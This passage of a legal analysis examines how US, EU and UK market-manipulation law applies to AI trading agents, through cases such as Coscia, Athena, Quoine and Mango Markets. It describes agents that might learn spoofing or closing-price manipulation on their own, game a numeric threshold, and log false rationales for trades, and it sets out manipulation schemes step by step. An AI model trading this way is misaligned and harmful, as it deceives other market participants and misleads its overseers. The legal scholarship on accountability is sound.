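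The same statute also prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period, when an exchange determines its settlement price. The CFTC applies this to orders as well as completed trades, and to positions built up beforehand to disrupt the close. A large effect on the settlement price is not enough by itself to violate the prohibition. Still, a firm could be liable for recklessness if its agent learned to distort a futures contract's settlement price. Recklessness would not be enough for liability under the anti-spoofing provision if the agent learned to spoof.

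Rule 180.1 could fill part of the gap. FIA's *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019) shows that the rule prohibits "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud. The CFTC adopted it in 2011, modeling it on Rule 10b-5 and defining recklessness similarly. The agency doesn't have to prove that the price moved or that anyone relied on the deception or lost money. The rule also covers ordinary sales of commodities, including bitcoin, which US courts have held to be a commodity, while the anti-spoofing provision covers only trading on CFTC-registered venues.

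While the CFTC was writing the rule, a group called PMAA commented that it wanted a recklessness standard, partly because of algorithmic manipulation. It also asked the CFTC to require logs and notices when a firm significantly changed an algorithm's code, including the way the program interpreted news and social networks. The CFTC considered that request outside the scope of the rule, but said a failure of supervision could count as evidence of a violation.

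The CFTC refused to rule out that a company can be reckless when no single employee was, reasoning that this theory encourages companies to communicate internally. Suppose an engineer knows only that the agent cancels nearly all its large bids, and a trader knows only that its profits come just after those bids appear. US courts disagree about whether an enforcer may combine the two employees' knowledge. The answer could determine whether a firm that divides the work on an agent among several teams is liable.

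Rule 180.2 is stricter about intent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on price manipulation* (2021) simply makes it unlawful to manipulate a price or attempt to. To prove that someone succeeded, the CFTC must show four things:

1. The accused could influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
3. The price was artificial.
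4. The accused caused the artificial price.

An attempt requires proof of an intent to affect the price and some act to carry it out. The hypothetical firm's agent made bids that could move the price and did, which might be evidence for the first, third and fourth elements of manipulation. The second element, intent, is missing, and the CFTC has said that recklessness can't replace it.

### Can a genuine order be manipulative?

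A spoofer's bid is a real offer that anyone can accept until he cancels it, and he would then have to pay. The purchases in the earlier benchmark example are even closer to ordinary trading, because the agent paid for all its shares and kept them. US courts and lawyers have long disagreed about whether trading of this kind, known as open-market manipulation, can be illegal solely because of the trader's intent.

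In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a trader's purpose alone can make trading illegal. Two brokers had supported the price of a newly issued stock by bidding high and buying shares that other people wanted to sell. They argued that real bids and purchases could not be manipulative. The wording of section 9(a)(2) supports the court's view, because it covers "actual" as well as "apparent" trading.

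In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), a borrower claimed that his lender had manipulated two stocks by selling them short. The appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the claim because the sales had not put false information into the market or created a false impression of supply and demand.

The CFTC lost a similar argument in *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018). The trading firm DRW had posted bids that raised the settlement price of a rarely traded interest-rate contract, which it already owned in large amounts. Anyone could have accepted the bids, and DRW believed the contract was worth more than DRW was bidding. The judge held that a trader must intend to create an artificial price, not merely to affect the price. The CFTC had proved neither that intent nor an artificial price.

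Critics think the regulators have interpreted their powers too broadly. The law firm Willkie (2019) argues that the CFTC, the SEC and two other agencies wrote rules that depart from the statutes, which prohibit only manipulative or deceptive devices. Another objection is that under a rule based only on purpose, two people could place identical orders and only one would be committing a crime. The counterargument is that real trades can cause harm. In the benchmark example, the people on the other side of the owner's contract lost money because of purchases that made sense only as a way to move the closing price.

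The argument for the purpose-only rule is strongest where the trade loses money by itself and profits only through another position, because there is then evidence besides the trader's thoughts. Economists from the consulting firm Brattle proposed defining manipulation in roughly this way when the CFTC was writing Rule 180.1, though their definition still required an intent to alter the price. The CFTC preferred to consider all the facts of each case.

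Spoofing is less controversial because a false bid misleads people about demand. But the bid misleads them only because whoever placed it plans to withdraw it, so we can't say what is false about it without referring to intent. DeFrancesco's *Spoofing* reports that soon after Michael Coscia's conviction, the first criminal one for spoofing, the former SEC official Gregg Berman warned that an algorithm could start spoofing after repeated adjustments even if its developers and traders never intended it to.

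The conduct part of the US rules on manipulation covers a great deal of ordinary trading, and only the required state of mind excludes it. If a program places the same orders as a manipulator, but no one has a manipulative purpose, US law has little else to distinguish those orders from lawful ones.

### The EU's effects-based rule

Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024), by contrast, an order or trade is manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or if it fixes the price at an artificial level. This part of the definition does not require intent or recklessness. Article 12(2)(c) includes orders and cancellations by "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies" that have such an effect, for instance by starting or worsening a trend.

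The hypothetical firm would probably fall within this rule. It is a legal person, it placed orders electronically, and the orders gave a false impression of demand. Its only defence would be to show that it acted for legitimate reasons and that its conduct matched an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally approved. Profit-seeking by an agent that nobody understood would be very unlikely to meet this test. American law instead places the burden of proof on the enforcer. The CFTC kept it there when US Senator Carl Levin proposed that traders should have to show their conduct was not manipulative.

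One difficulty with an effects-based test is deciding whether a signal is false without considering anyone's intentions. A bid for 20,000 shares suggests that somebody wants to buy 20,000 shares. If the agent always cancels before other traders can reach the bid, that demand was never available, regardless of what anyone at the firm intended. An investigator may be able to check this by running the agent in a simulator and letting sellers approach its bids. Human traders can't be rerun this way, so the test could be easier to apply to programs than to people.

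Intent still has a limited role in EU law. A supplementary regulation from 2016 describes layering and spoofing partly in terms of orders that the trader doesn't intend to execute. National law can also require fault before a regulator imposes a fine. In Germany, for example, the manipulation must be intentional or grossly careless. So a firm could commit manipulation as EU law defines it and still avoid a fine in some countries.

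Article 12 also covers other schemes from the earlier sections:

- **Trading at the close.** Buying or selling at the opening or closing of the market is manipulation if it has, or is likely to have, the effect of misleading investors who act on the displayed prices. An agent that learned to push up a closing price could meet this test even though all its orders executed.
- **False information.** Somebody who spreads a false statement is liable only if he "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. This is a negligence standard, easier to prove than recklessness. A firm that let an agent publish unchecked claims about shares could have trouble meeting it.
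- **Undisclosed positions.** Voicing an opinion about a share in the media while holding a position, and then profiting from the effect on the price, is manipulation unless the person properly discloses the conflict of interest. This fits Byrd's agent that wrote social media posts better than the rule on false information does, because an opinion need not be false to move a price.

An effects-based rule can prohibit conduct that most people consider acceptable. A Deutsche Bank trader asked in DeFrancesco's column whether it was deceitful to display only 100 shares of a 1,000-share order. He wanted to trade all of them, but showing the full amount would have moved the price against him. Read literally, a rule against misleading signals might cover that order, although exchanges commonly offer order types that hide part of the quantity. Cartea and colleagues' market maker raises a similar problem,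 because some of its large orders mislead other traders even though it is willing to have them executed. Regulators have to use judgment in such cases, so firms have to guess what regulators will decide.

### Intent in EU criminal law

Criminal liability in the EU is narrower. *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014), part of Directive 2014/57/EU, requires member states to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally". The article covers orders that give false signals but omits the words "or is likely to give". Member states must set the maximum prison sentence at four years or more.

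Nobody at the hypothetical firm acted intentionally, so the directive would not require any country to prosecute. But the directive sets only a minimum, and countries may also punish recklessness. As a result, regulators can act against harmful trading without proving a purpose, while prosecutors generally have to prove one to secure a prison sentence.

### The United Kingdom and the Swift Trade case

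The UK kept the EU regulation when it left the Union, so Article 12 of its own Market Abuse Regulation has the same test. English courts had already taken a similar approach under earlier legislation. In *Winterflood Securities v. FSA* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that market abuse did not require intent, rejecting a market maker's argument that it must have intended to mislead someone to commit the offense.

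The main British layering case concerned Swift Trade, a Canadian firm whose day traders worked from offices around the world. In 2007 and the first days of 2008, the traders placed large orders at several price levels on one side of the book, traded on the other side, and canceled the large orders. They often then repeated the process in the opposite direction. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, fined the firm £8 million in 2011.

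Swift Trade argued that its conduct fell outside the rules on share trading because its traders had not ordered any shares themselves. They had ordered contracts for difference, which pay the change in a share's price, and their brokers' systems had automatically sent matching share orders to the London Stock Exchange. A tribunal rejected this argument in January 2013, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the tribunal that December.

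*Swift Trade* suggests that a firm can't avoid the UK rule by pointing out that a machine sent the final order. It is weaker support for holding a firm liable when its agent learned to spoof by itself, because Swift Trade's traders chose the strategy and knew what it did, while this firm didn't know what its agent would do. *Winterflood* is more helpful here because it treats the lack of a manipulative purpose as no defense.

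Britain did not join the EU's criminal directive and has its own offenses in the Financial Services Act 2012. Section 90 makes it a crime to create a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment, or of its price or value. The accused must intend to create the impression. The prosecution must also prove one of two further things:

- The accused intended the impression to induce someone to trade or to refrain from trading.
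- The accused knew the impression was false or was reckless about whether it was, and either intended a gain or loss to result or knew that one was likely.

A defendant can therefore be guilty if they were reckless about whether the impression was false, but only if they intended to create it. The hypothetical firm didn't intend to create any impression, so it would not be guilty. Section 89 covers misleading statements and section 91 covers benchmarks. The maximum sentence under either section, or for creating a misleading impression, is ten years.

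### Recent changes and proposals

None of these rules had changed in substance by the middle of 2026. Amendments to the EU regulation took effect on June 5, but they mainly concern when companies must publish inside information. *EU MAR and UK MAR* (Tricot, Hutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amendments leave the offenses and definitions essentially unchanged. The UK had not made matching changes, and the timing of its own planned reform was unclear. In the United States, the CFTC's part on manipulation still contained only Rules 180.1 and 180.2, according to CustomsMobile's *Prohibition Against Manipulation*, a copy of the regulations checked on July 18.

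Regulators have said little about how state-of-mind requirements apply to trading agents. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI. Husch Blackwell lawyers point out on LexBlog that the advisory did not address how rules that depend on intent would work for an autonomous system. They consider it unclear who, if anyone, would have the required state of mind. Their view is fair for the anti-spoofing provision and Rule 180.2 but somewhat too pessimistic for Rule 180.1, because an enforcer could argue that a person was reckless in training, releasing or failing to monitor the agent, even if nobody intended any particular order.

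*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation for the EU and several layers of liability, because reinforcement learning agents may manipulate markets regardless of what any human intended. Such a definition would have to specify whose losses count. In Byrd's simulated market, for example, spoofing hurt the imbalance traders but left the ordinary traders better off.

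## Proving intent when a program placed the orders

A program with fixed rules can be good evidence of intent, because somebody had to decide when it should place an order and when it should cancel. US enforcers used such evidence in their first criminal spoofing case and in their first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm. In both cases they also had statements by the people behind the program. An agent that learned on its own to manipulate a market would leave similar trading records, but its code might contain no rule that shows intent, and people might never have discussed manipulating the market.

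### Coscia's decoy orders

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, ran two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader for about ten weeks from August 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of his trading in copper. The programs offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then posted large bids at three rising prices just below that offer. The bids suggested strong demand, and the five contracts sold. The programs then bid for five contracts at a slightly lower price, posted offers totaling 184 contracts to push the market down, bought the five, and canceled the large offers. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, or some tens of dollars a round.

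A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing measurable separated his intent from theirs. He also argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, gave the most damaging testimony. He said Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms. The programs canceled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, when another trader had filled part of a large order, or when the small order had filled completely.

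The trading records supported Park's account.

| Measure | Coscia's orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size divided by average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

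The best answer to the 98 percent argument is to compare Coscia's large orders with his small ones. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Of the traders the exchange looked at in that period, only Coscia canceled his large orders at a completely different rate from his small ones. A market maker may cancel nearly all of its orders, but it has no obvious reason to cancel large and small ones at such different rates.

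The Seventh Circuit upheld Coscia's conviction. It reasoned that a lawful trader cancels because of something that happens after he places the order, whereas Coscia intended from the start to cancel every large order. The distinction is somewhat blurred because Coscia's programs also waited for an event before cancelling, but one of those events was the passing of a few milliseconds, which was bound to happen. The programs also cancelled large orders once they were partly filled. This is stronger evidence of his intent, since a trader who wanted the contracts would have been glad to get some of them. The judges added that no single piece of circumstantial evidence necessarily proves spoofing, and they relied on all of it together.

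Byrd's learned spoofer, described earlier, might produce much the same statistics, but a prosecutor would have no witness like Park and could not point to a cancellation rule that a person had chosen.

### Athena's closing trades

The SEC (2014) found that Athena Capital Research used an algorithm its staff called Gravy to manipulate the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks from June to December 2009. Athena's purpose was harder to infer from its trades than a spoofer's, because it wanted its orders to execute, while spoofers try to avoid having their large orders filled.

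Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction and announces beforehand which stocks have more buy orders than sell orders, or the reverse. *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (Carberry, Little and Pell, 2014) explains that Athena placed an auction order to fill the imbalance and then built up the opposite position in ordinary trading, much of it in the last two seconds of the day.

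In a hypothetical case, Athena commits to sell 10,000 shares in the auction and has to buy them first. It buys 8,000 at $20.00 and the last 2,000, just before the close, at an average of $20.03, for a total of $200,060. If the late purchases push the closing price to $20.04, Athena receives $200,400 and makes $340. If it had bought all the shares at $20.00 and the price had stayed there, it would have made nothing.

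Athena's auction orders executed at least partly more than 98 percent of the time, so it ran little risk of buying shares it could not sell. That weakens the innocent explanation for buying late, which is that a cautious firm might wait because its auction orders would execute only if the gap still existed at the close. Athena's trades also made up over 70 percent of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the final seconds.

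Athena's emails made an innocent explanation less plausible. Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014) describes a day when the firm's Gravy algorithm bought or sold only about a quarter of its target and didn't move the price. A manager told two colleagues to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size." When Nasdaq sent an automated warning about orders meant to manipulate closing prices, Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose."

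The message about size is the more incriminating of the two. A firm that only wanted to buy shares cheaply would have been pleased that its purchases hadn't raised the price, but Athena's manager treated this as a problem to fix. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence.

A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for its profit after the auction could learn to make the same trades. If large late purchases earned more than small ones, training would increase the size of the agent's purchases without anyone needing to email an instruction.

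### Removing the human purpose

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in the third article of a five-part 2026 series that manipulation law has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market. According to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, he argues that agentic AI threatens this assumption "in a particularly direct way."

How serious the threat is depends on what the people behind the agent knew. The table applies the mental standards from the previous section to four hypothetical owners whose agents post identical false bids. Coscia belongs in the top row, and the other rows are an interpretation. Athena doesn't fit the table because its scheme depended on orders that executed.

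| The owner | Purpose of moving prices or inducing trades | Intent to cancel | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the program written to spoof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asked only for profit, but knows the agent is spoofing | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored warnings | No | No, unless he deliberately avoided the truth | Yes, if the danger was obvious | Yes |
| Could not have known | No | No | No | No |

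The owner who knows about the spoofing never asked for it, but each day he decides to let the agent place more orders that he expects it to cancel. He could reply that expecting the cancellations is different from intending them. That defense is weak if he also knows that the profit comes from the false bids, because he can't want this profit without wanting the method that produces it. If he knows only that the agent cancels its large bids, and not why that is profitable, an enforcer will struggle to prove that his purpose was to move the price. Purpose is therefore the first standard to become doubtful, slightly before intent to cancel.

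Both fail for an owner who ignored warnings, such as a query from the exchange or a failed test. He doesn't know that the agent is spoofing, though he could easily find out. Recklessness describes his conduct well. US courts can also treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That doctrine may cover an owner who deletes every alert unread because he suspects what it contains, but it probably doesn't cover one who missed the alerts because he was behind on his email.

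Recklessness is slightly harder to prove than negligence. An owner who received no warning but skipped a test that other firms routinely run might be negligent without being reckless. The owner in the bottom row ran the tests and monitored the cancellations, but his agent later found a form of spoofing that neither check would reveal. He is blameless under every standard in the table. The main EU and UK rules could still apply to his firm, because they depend on the effect of the orders.

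What an owner knows about an agent's spoofing can change while the agent trades. A spoofing agent usually has to repeat the scheme many times to make much money, and each repetition adds to the record. An owner who could not have known about the spoofing in the first week may be ignoring warnings by the fourth. Investigators would have to establish when the owner learned each fact, as well as what the agent did.

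### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

When two programs make a deal, a court that needs to establish a state of mind has to decide whose to examine. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute. Judges could apply similar reasoning to a trading agent, although the case doesn't concern manipulation and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

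B2C2 ran a market-making program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The program calculated its prices from other orders in the book. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it could keep working if the book was nearly empty. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program, which accounted for about 98 percent of market-making on the exchange, and the order book thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

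The best price available was the fallback Boonen had set. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the 12 or so bitcoin it was worth at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the four judges in the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether, when he set the price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything that he or the person running the program learned afterwards, up to the time of the trade. B2C2 won on this point because Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm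 if something unexpected happened, and he hadn't considered the forced purchases that later took place at that price.

The court emphasized that B2C2's program was deterministic, by which it meant that the program always gave the same output for the same input and couldn't develop responses of its own. Handwritten code usually has both properties, but a trained program can have the first without the second. If Byrd stopped training his agent and always let it take the action with the highest Q value, it would do the same thing whenever it faced the same situation, but Byrd didn't choose those actions. A court can ask Boonen why he picked 10 bitcoin, but if it asked Byrd why his agent gives a high value to posting a bid, he could only describe how the agent was trained.

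For a learning agent, the period after programming is more useful to an investigator than the programming itself. A court could ask whether the people running the agent had learned that its large bids were profitable because other traders misread them, and had let it continue for that reason. This test would cover an owner who knew about the spoofing, and also one who ignored warnings if the rule treated what he should have known as knowledge. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own."

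Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown." Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that the parties had not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produced. His test requires no foresight from the programmer, so it would work just as well for a learning agent. But it is better suited to undoing a trade than to punishing someone, because a fine or prison sentence would then depend on what a person would have realized if he had been watching.

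### An agent's logged reasoning

Language-model agents often record a reason for each trade. A log might contain a plan to post a large bid, sell when the price rises and then cancel the bid. This would read much like an Athena email, but Athena's managers were people, whose purpose the law can attribute to their firm. The log doesn't show that anyone at the agent's firm had the same purpose.

An entry in the agent's log can be evidence about the people at the firm. If a supervisor read the entry and left the agent running, the entry helps prove what the supervisor knew. If the firm's software flagged it and nobody looked, it supports a finding of recklessness. The log may also contain the owner's instructions. A prompt telling the agent to make demand look strong before selling would be evidence against whoever wrote it, just as Coscia's request to his programmer, Park, was evidence against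 him.

A log is a less reliable guide to why the agent acted. Ren and colleagues warned that a stated rationale can be wrong about the cause of a decision. An agent whose prompt demands legal compliance may describe a spoof as providing liquidity. Conversely, a model trained on many accounts of spoofing might give spoofing as the reason for an order it would have placed anyway. People also give false reasons, but a lawyer can question them under oath and compare their answers.

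Investigators should check the agent's log against its orders. If the log gives buying as the reason for its bids, the agent should usually have let them execute when sellers approached. Comparing fill rates, as in *Coscia*, would help, as would rerunning the agent in a simulator.

Lawyers have long advised trading firms to keep better records of why they trade as they do. In 2014 Mayer Brown suggested documenting the legitimate rationale for a trading pattern, because intent can be difficult to disprove. In 2026 lawyers at Ropes & Gray recommended clearly documenting what an AI tool's user intends and regularly auditing how the algorithm trades. An audit is more informative than a statement of good intentions, which is weak evidence because it is so easy to write. But an audit is also riskier for the firm, because if it finds spoofing, the firm can no longer claim it didn't know.

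### Proposals to change the intent requirement

The law professor Yesha Yadav argued in 2016 that intent, negligence and strict liability all fit algorithmic trading badly. Intent is hard to show when a program acts on its own in conditions its designer did not foresee. Negligence is hard to judge because errors are so common in complex programs that it is difficult to say which ones a careful firm would have avoided. Strict liability for all errors could drive useful traders out of the market. Each of the main proposals accepts one of these difficulties to avoid another.

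**The law could define manipulation by conduct or harm instead of intent.** Michael Barr and his colleagues, who studied whether an agent would learn to manipulate a benchmark, support a definition based on conduct. Azzutti's similar definition, mentioned in the previous section, is based on harm. An enforcer would no longer have to prove intent, and two traders who placed identical orders would be treated the same. All four owners in the table could be liable.

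The prohibited conduct is hard to define. Suppose a rule prohibited anyone from filling small orders at more than 100 times the rate of large orders on the other side. Coscia's ratio was about 445 on the Chicago exchange and 104 on the other exchange, so he would have broken the rule on both. But an agent trained to avoid penalties might settle at 99, and an honest firm with unusual customers might occasionally exceed 100. A less specific standard, such as harm to the market, would be harder to evade, but firms would also have more trouble complying with it.

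In US criminal law, the intent requirement also helps defend the spoofing ban against the claim that it is too vague. Coscia argued that the ban's vagueness let prosecutors enforce it arbitrarily. The Seventh Circuit answered partly that they could charge only people they believed a jury would find had intended to cancel their orders. Without the intent requirement, that answer would no longer work, and a trader who cancels 98 percent of his orders for good reasons would be at greater risk of prosecution. The vagueness objection is weaker for civil fines, and the EU already uses an effects-based rule for those.

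In 2018, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed a sliding scale for proving intent. Courts would keep the ordinary intent test when people closely supervise a transparent system, and would relax it when the system is opaque or runs on its own. An owner who deployed an opaque agent with little supervision could be liable for taking that risk, even without intending the result. Firms would have more reason to check for spoofing than under a rule that requires actual knowledge, which can reward them for not checking.

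US law already punishes recklessness under Rules 10b-5 and 180.1, so a recklessness standard would change the anti-spoofing provision most. The usual objection is that nobody has settled what careful deployment requires, and a court might decide after the fact that any test the firm skipped was obvious. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a few minimum requirements, such as training records, a simulator run and a monthly comparison of fill rates. These would still miss some schemes, and complying would be more expensive for a small firm than for a large one. An owner who could not have known about the manipulation would still not be liable.

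A court could treat the agent's objective as the relevant state of mind and attribute it to the firm, as it does with an employee's intent. It might infer the objective from experiments. Suppose agents post large false bids when trained in a market where other traders react to orders, but never do so when trained in a market where nobody reacts. Then the bids exist because of their effect on other traders. This test would distinguish a spoofer from a market maker better than a cancellation rate would.

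The test would also catch some innocent behavior. An agent that splits a large purchase into small orders does so because other traders would react to the full size, but hardly anyone considers that manipulation. The test would need another condition, such as that the displayed quantity was never really available. Results would also depend on the simulator, and each side would bring its own. The comparison with employees is imperfect because an employee can understand a prohibition and be at fault for ignoring it. Any blame for a program's trades has to fall on people who, in the hardest cases, did nothing wrong.

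**Strict liability** would make the firm that owns an agent answer for the agent's manipulation regardless of what anyone knew. The rule is simple, and it puts the cost on the party that profits from the agent and can switch it off. Yadav objects that it would also penalize unavoidable errors. Bathaee rejects it too, partly because large companies could absorb the cost while new competitors might be unable to.

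A milder version would make the firm give up the agent's profit without finding the firm at fault. This is easier to defend because a blameless firm has no strong claim to money made by misleading others. But it would do little for the victims if they lost far more than the agent gained, as they did in Byrd's simulation.

### The case for keeping present law

The opposing view is that people remain responsible for what an independent agent does because they make the important decisions. They choose its reward, its available actions and the market it trains in, decide whether to test it, and can turn it off. Existing rules allow an enforcer to ask what they knew when they made those choices.

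The examples of the four owners support this argument more than they first appear to. Present US law can reach the owner who ordered the spoofing, the owner who knows about it and, on the basis of recklessness, the owner who ignored warnings. Only the owner who could not have known escapes all the fault-based rules, and he is unlikely to stay ignorant for long because trading firms study where their profits come from. Coscia's programs placed over 450,000 large orders in ten weeks, and an attentive owner would find it hard to overlook an agent that behaved like them.

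Intent is also easier to prove than critics sometimes suggest. Coscia never admitted that he meant to cancel his orders. In a pretrial deposition, he said he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger, and that the cancellation rules were "just how it was programmed." At trial he added only that they reduced his risk. The jury could infer his intent from the program's design and the statistics. A jury could similarly infer the intent of an owner who received a monthly report showing that his agent filled a third of its small orders and almost none of its large ones.

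Defenders of present law can add that requiring intent protects people who make honest mistakes. Markets need people to place and cancel orders quickly, and a firm that could be punished for an honest mistake may quote worse prices or stop quoting. Prison is especially hard to justify for someone who took every reasonable precaution. If the concern is that enforcers discover manipulation too late, better supervision may help more than a new definition. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* recommends updating disclosures, examinations and stress tests to cover risks from AI, and letting regulators use AI in that work.

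So far the cases fit this view. In both Coscia and Athena, people planned the manipulation, and existing law was enough to punish it. But such cases are the easiest to find and prove, so we can't infer from them how often agents manipulate markets without a human plan. The anti-spoofing provision doesn't cover recklessness, and Rule 180.1 only partly fills that gap. Extending the provision to recklessness, at least for civil penalties, would close most of the gap without making every canceled order suspect.

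The argument from human control is weakest when a retail customer connects a vendor's agent to his brokerage account. He only asked it to make money, may never see the canceled orders, and wouldn't recognize spoofing if he did. The vendor knows how it trained the model but may not see this customer's trades, while the broker sees the trades but doesn't know how the model was trained. Each could truthfully deny knowing enough to be reckless, even though together they had all the information needed to stop the agent.

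## Whether deceiving a trading program counts as fraud or manipulation

When a person sets out to exploit someone else's trading agent, his intent is seldom hard to prove, and the dispute is usually about whether he deceived anyone. A program that always reacts to the same event in the same way is easy to study, and traders have always profited from predictable opponents. Courts in Norway and the United States have had to decide when exploiting such a program becomes a crime, and defendants have won more often than one might expect.

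### Two day traders and a pricing program

Norwegian day traders Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby independently worked out how a program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers, set its prices. The shipping newspaper TradeWinds reported that the program failed to distinguish small trades from large ones. The men drove up the program's price by buying smaller and smaller lots of thinly traded shares, then sold their shares at a profit. They made about $50,000 on shares in two shipowners and an energy company. According to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*, the trading took place between November 2007 and March 2008.

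In a hypothetical version, the program bids 99.80 kroner for a share and offers it at 100.00, and it raises both prices by 0.10 after every purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100.00. He then makes nine purchases of ten shares each, at prices rising from 100.10 to 100.90. The program now bids 100.80, and he sells all 1,090 shares to it at that price for a profit of 827 kroner. This is an extreme case of the non-linear price impact described earlier, because the size of a trade has no effect on how much the price changes.

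In 2010 a court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and fined him 165,000 kroner. Larsen received a suspended sentence of 90 days and a fine of 105,000 kroner. Larsen denied setting out to "trick the robot". "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," he said, as Information Age reported.

The men appealed and won, arguing that predicting an algorithm's reaction is not manipulation. Prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court, which acquitted the men in 2012 by three votes to two. According to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, the court decided that they had acted with full transparency. Two expert witnesses had described such trading as common market practice, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

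The point about transparency is partly persuasive, because the men really bought the shares, and Timber Hill could see each purchase and had chosen how to respond to it. But the smallest purchases apparently served only to raise the program's price. In thinly traded shares, Timber Hill's quote may also have been the best available, in which case any other investor who bought at that moment overpaid too.

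A US court could easily reach a different result if it followed *Markowski*, which treats purpose alone as enough to make real trades illegal. A court that followed *Colkitt* and required false information to have entered the market might rule for the two traders.

### Spoof orders as implied false statements

US prosecutors have also charged spoofers with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications. The deception must be material, meaning it could influence the recipient's decision. Spoofers make no explicit statement, so prosecutors argue that every order implies its owner is willing to trade, and that this implication is false if the owner has already decided to cancel.

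The leading case concerns James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, two Deutsche Bank traders who spoofed precious-metals futures, partly before Congress banned spoofing by name. They argued that their orders were genuine because anyone could have traded against them. In *United States v. Chanu* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld their convictions and accepted that an implied misrepresentation is enough for wire fraud. It had already rejected a similar defense from Michael Coscia, reasoning that real orders can still create a false impression of the market.

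Coscia was convicted even though machines read most of his orders. This makes sense because the people who write a trading program decide how it should treat a large bid, and they rely on most bids being genuine. A spoofer exploits that assumption whether or not anyone is watching the screen.

English law explicitly covers false representations made to machines. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make one by submitting it to a system that responds without human intervention. The prosecution must prove dishonesty and an intent to cause a gain or loss, but doesn't have to show that the lie worked.

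The US theory becomes less convincing the more an order is supposed to imply. An order states a price and a quantity, and everyone knows that its owner may cancel it. An investor who wants to trade 1,000 shares but displays only 100 has implied nothing false about the 100. The theory is easiest to defend if placing an order implies only that its owner is willing, at that moment, to trade that quantity at that price.

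### Eisenberg and the Mango Markets loan

Mango Markets was a crypto trading platform run by a protocol, a program on a blockchain that executes trades and loans automatically. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used it to obtain about $110 million in four steps:

1. He traded with himself through two accounts, so that one held a large bet on a rise in MNGO, the platform's own token, and the other held the opposite bet.
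2. He bought MNGO on other exchanges, where Mango's software looked up the price, and the price rose steeply.
3. The first account now showed an enormous paper profit. The second showed an equal loss, but he could abandon it.
4. He borrowed other users' crypto against the paper profit and withdrew it.

For example, if the first account had bet on 100 million tokens at 4 cents and the price had risen to 40 cents, Mango would have counted a $36 million profit as collateral, even though nobody could have sold that many tokens at 40 cents.

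Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge vacated the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that prosecutors could decide whether to retry him on those charges.

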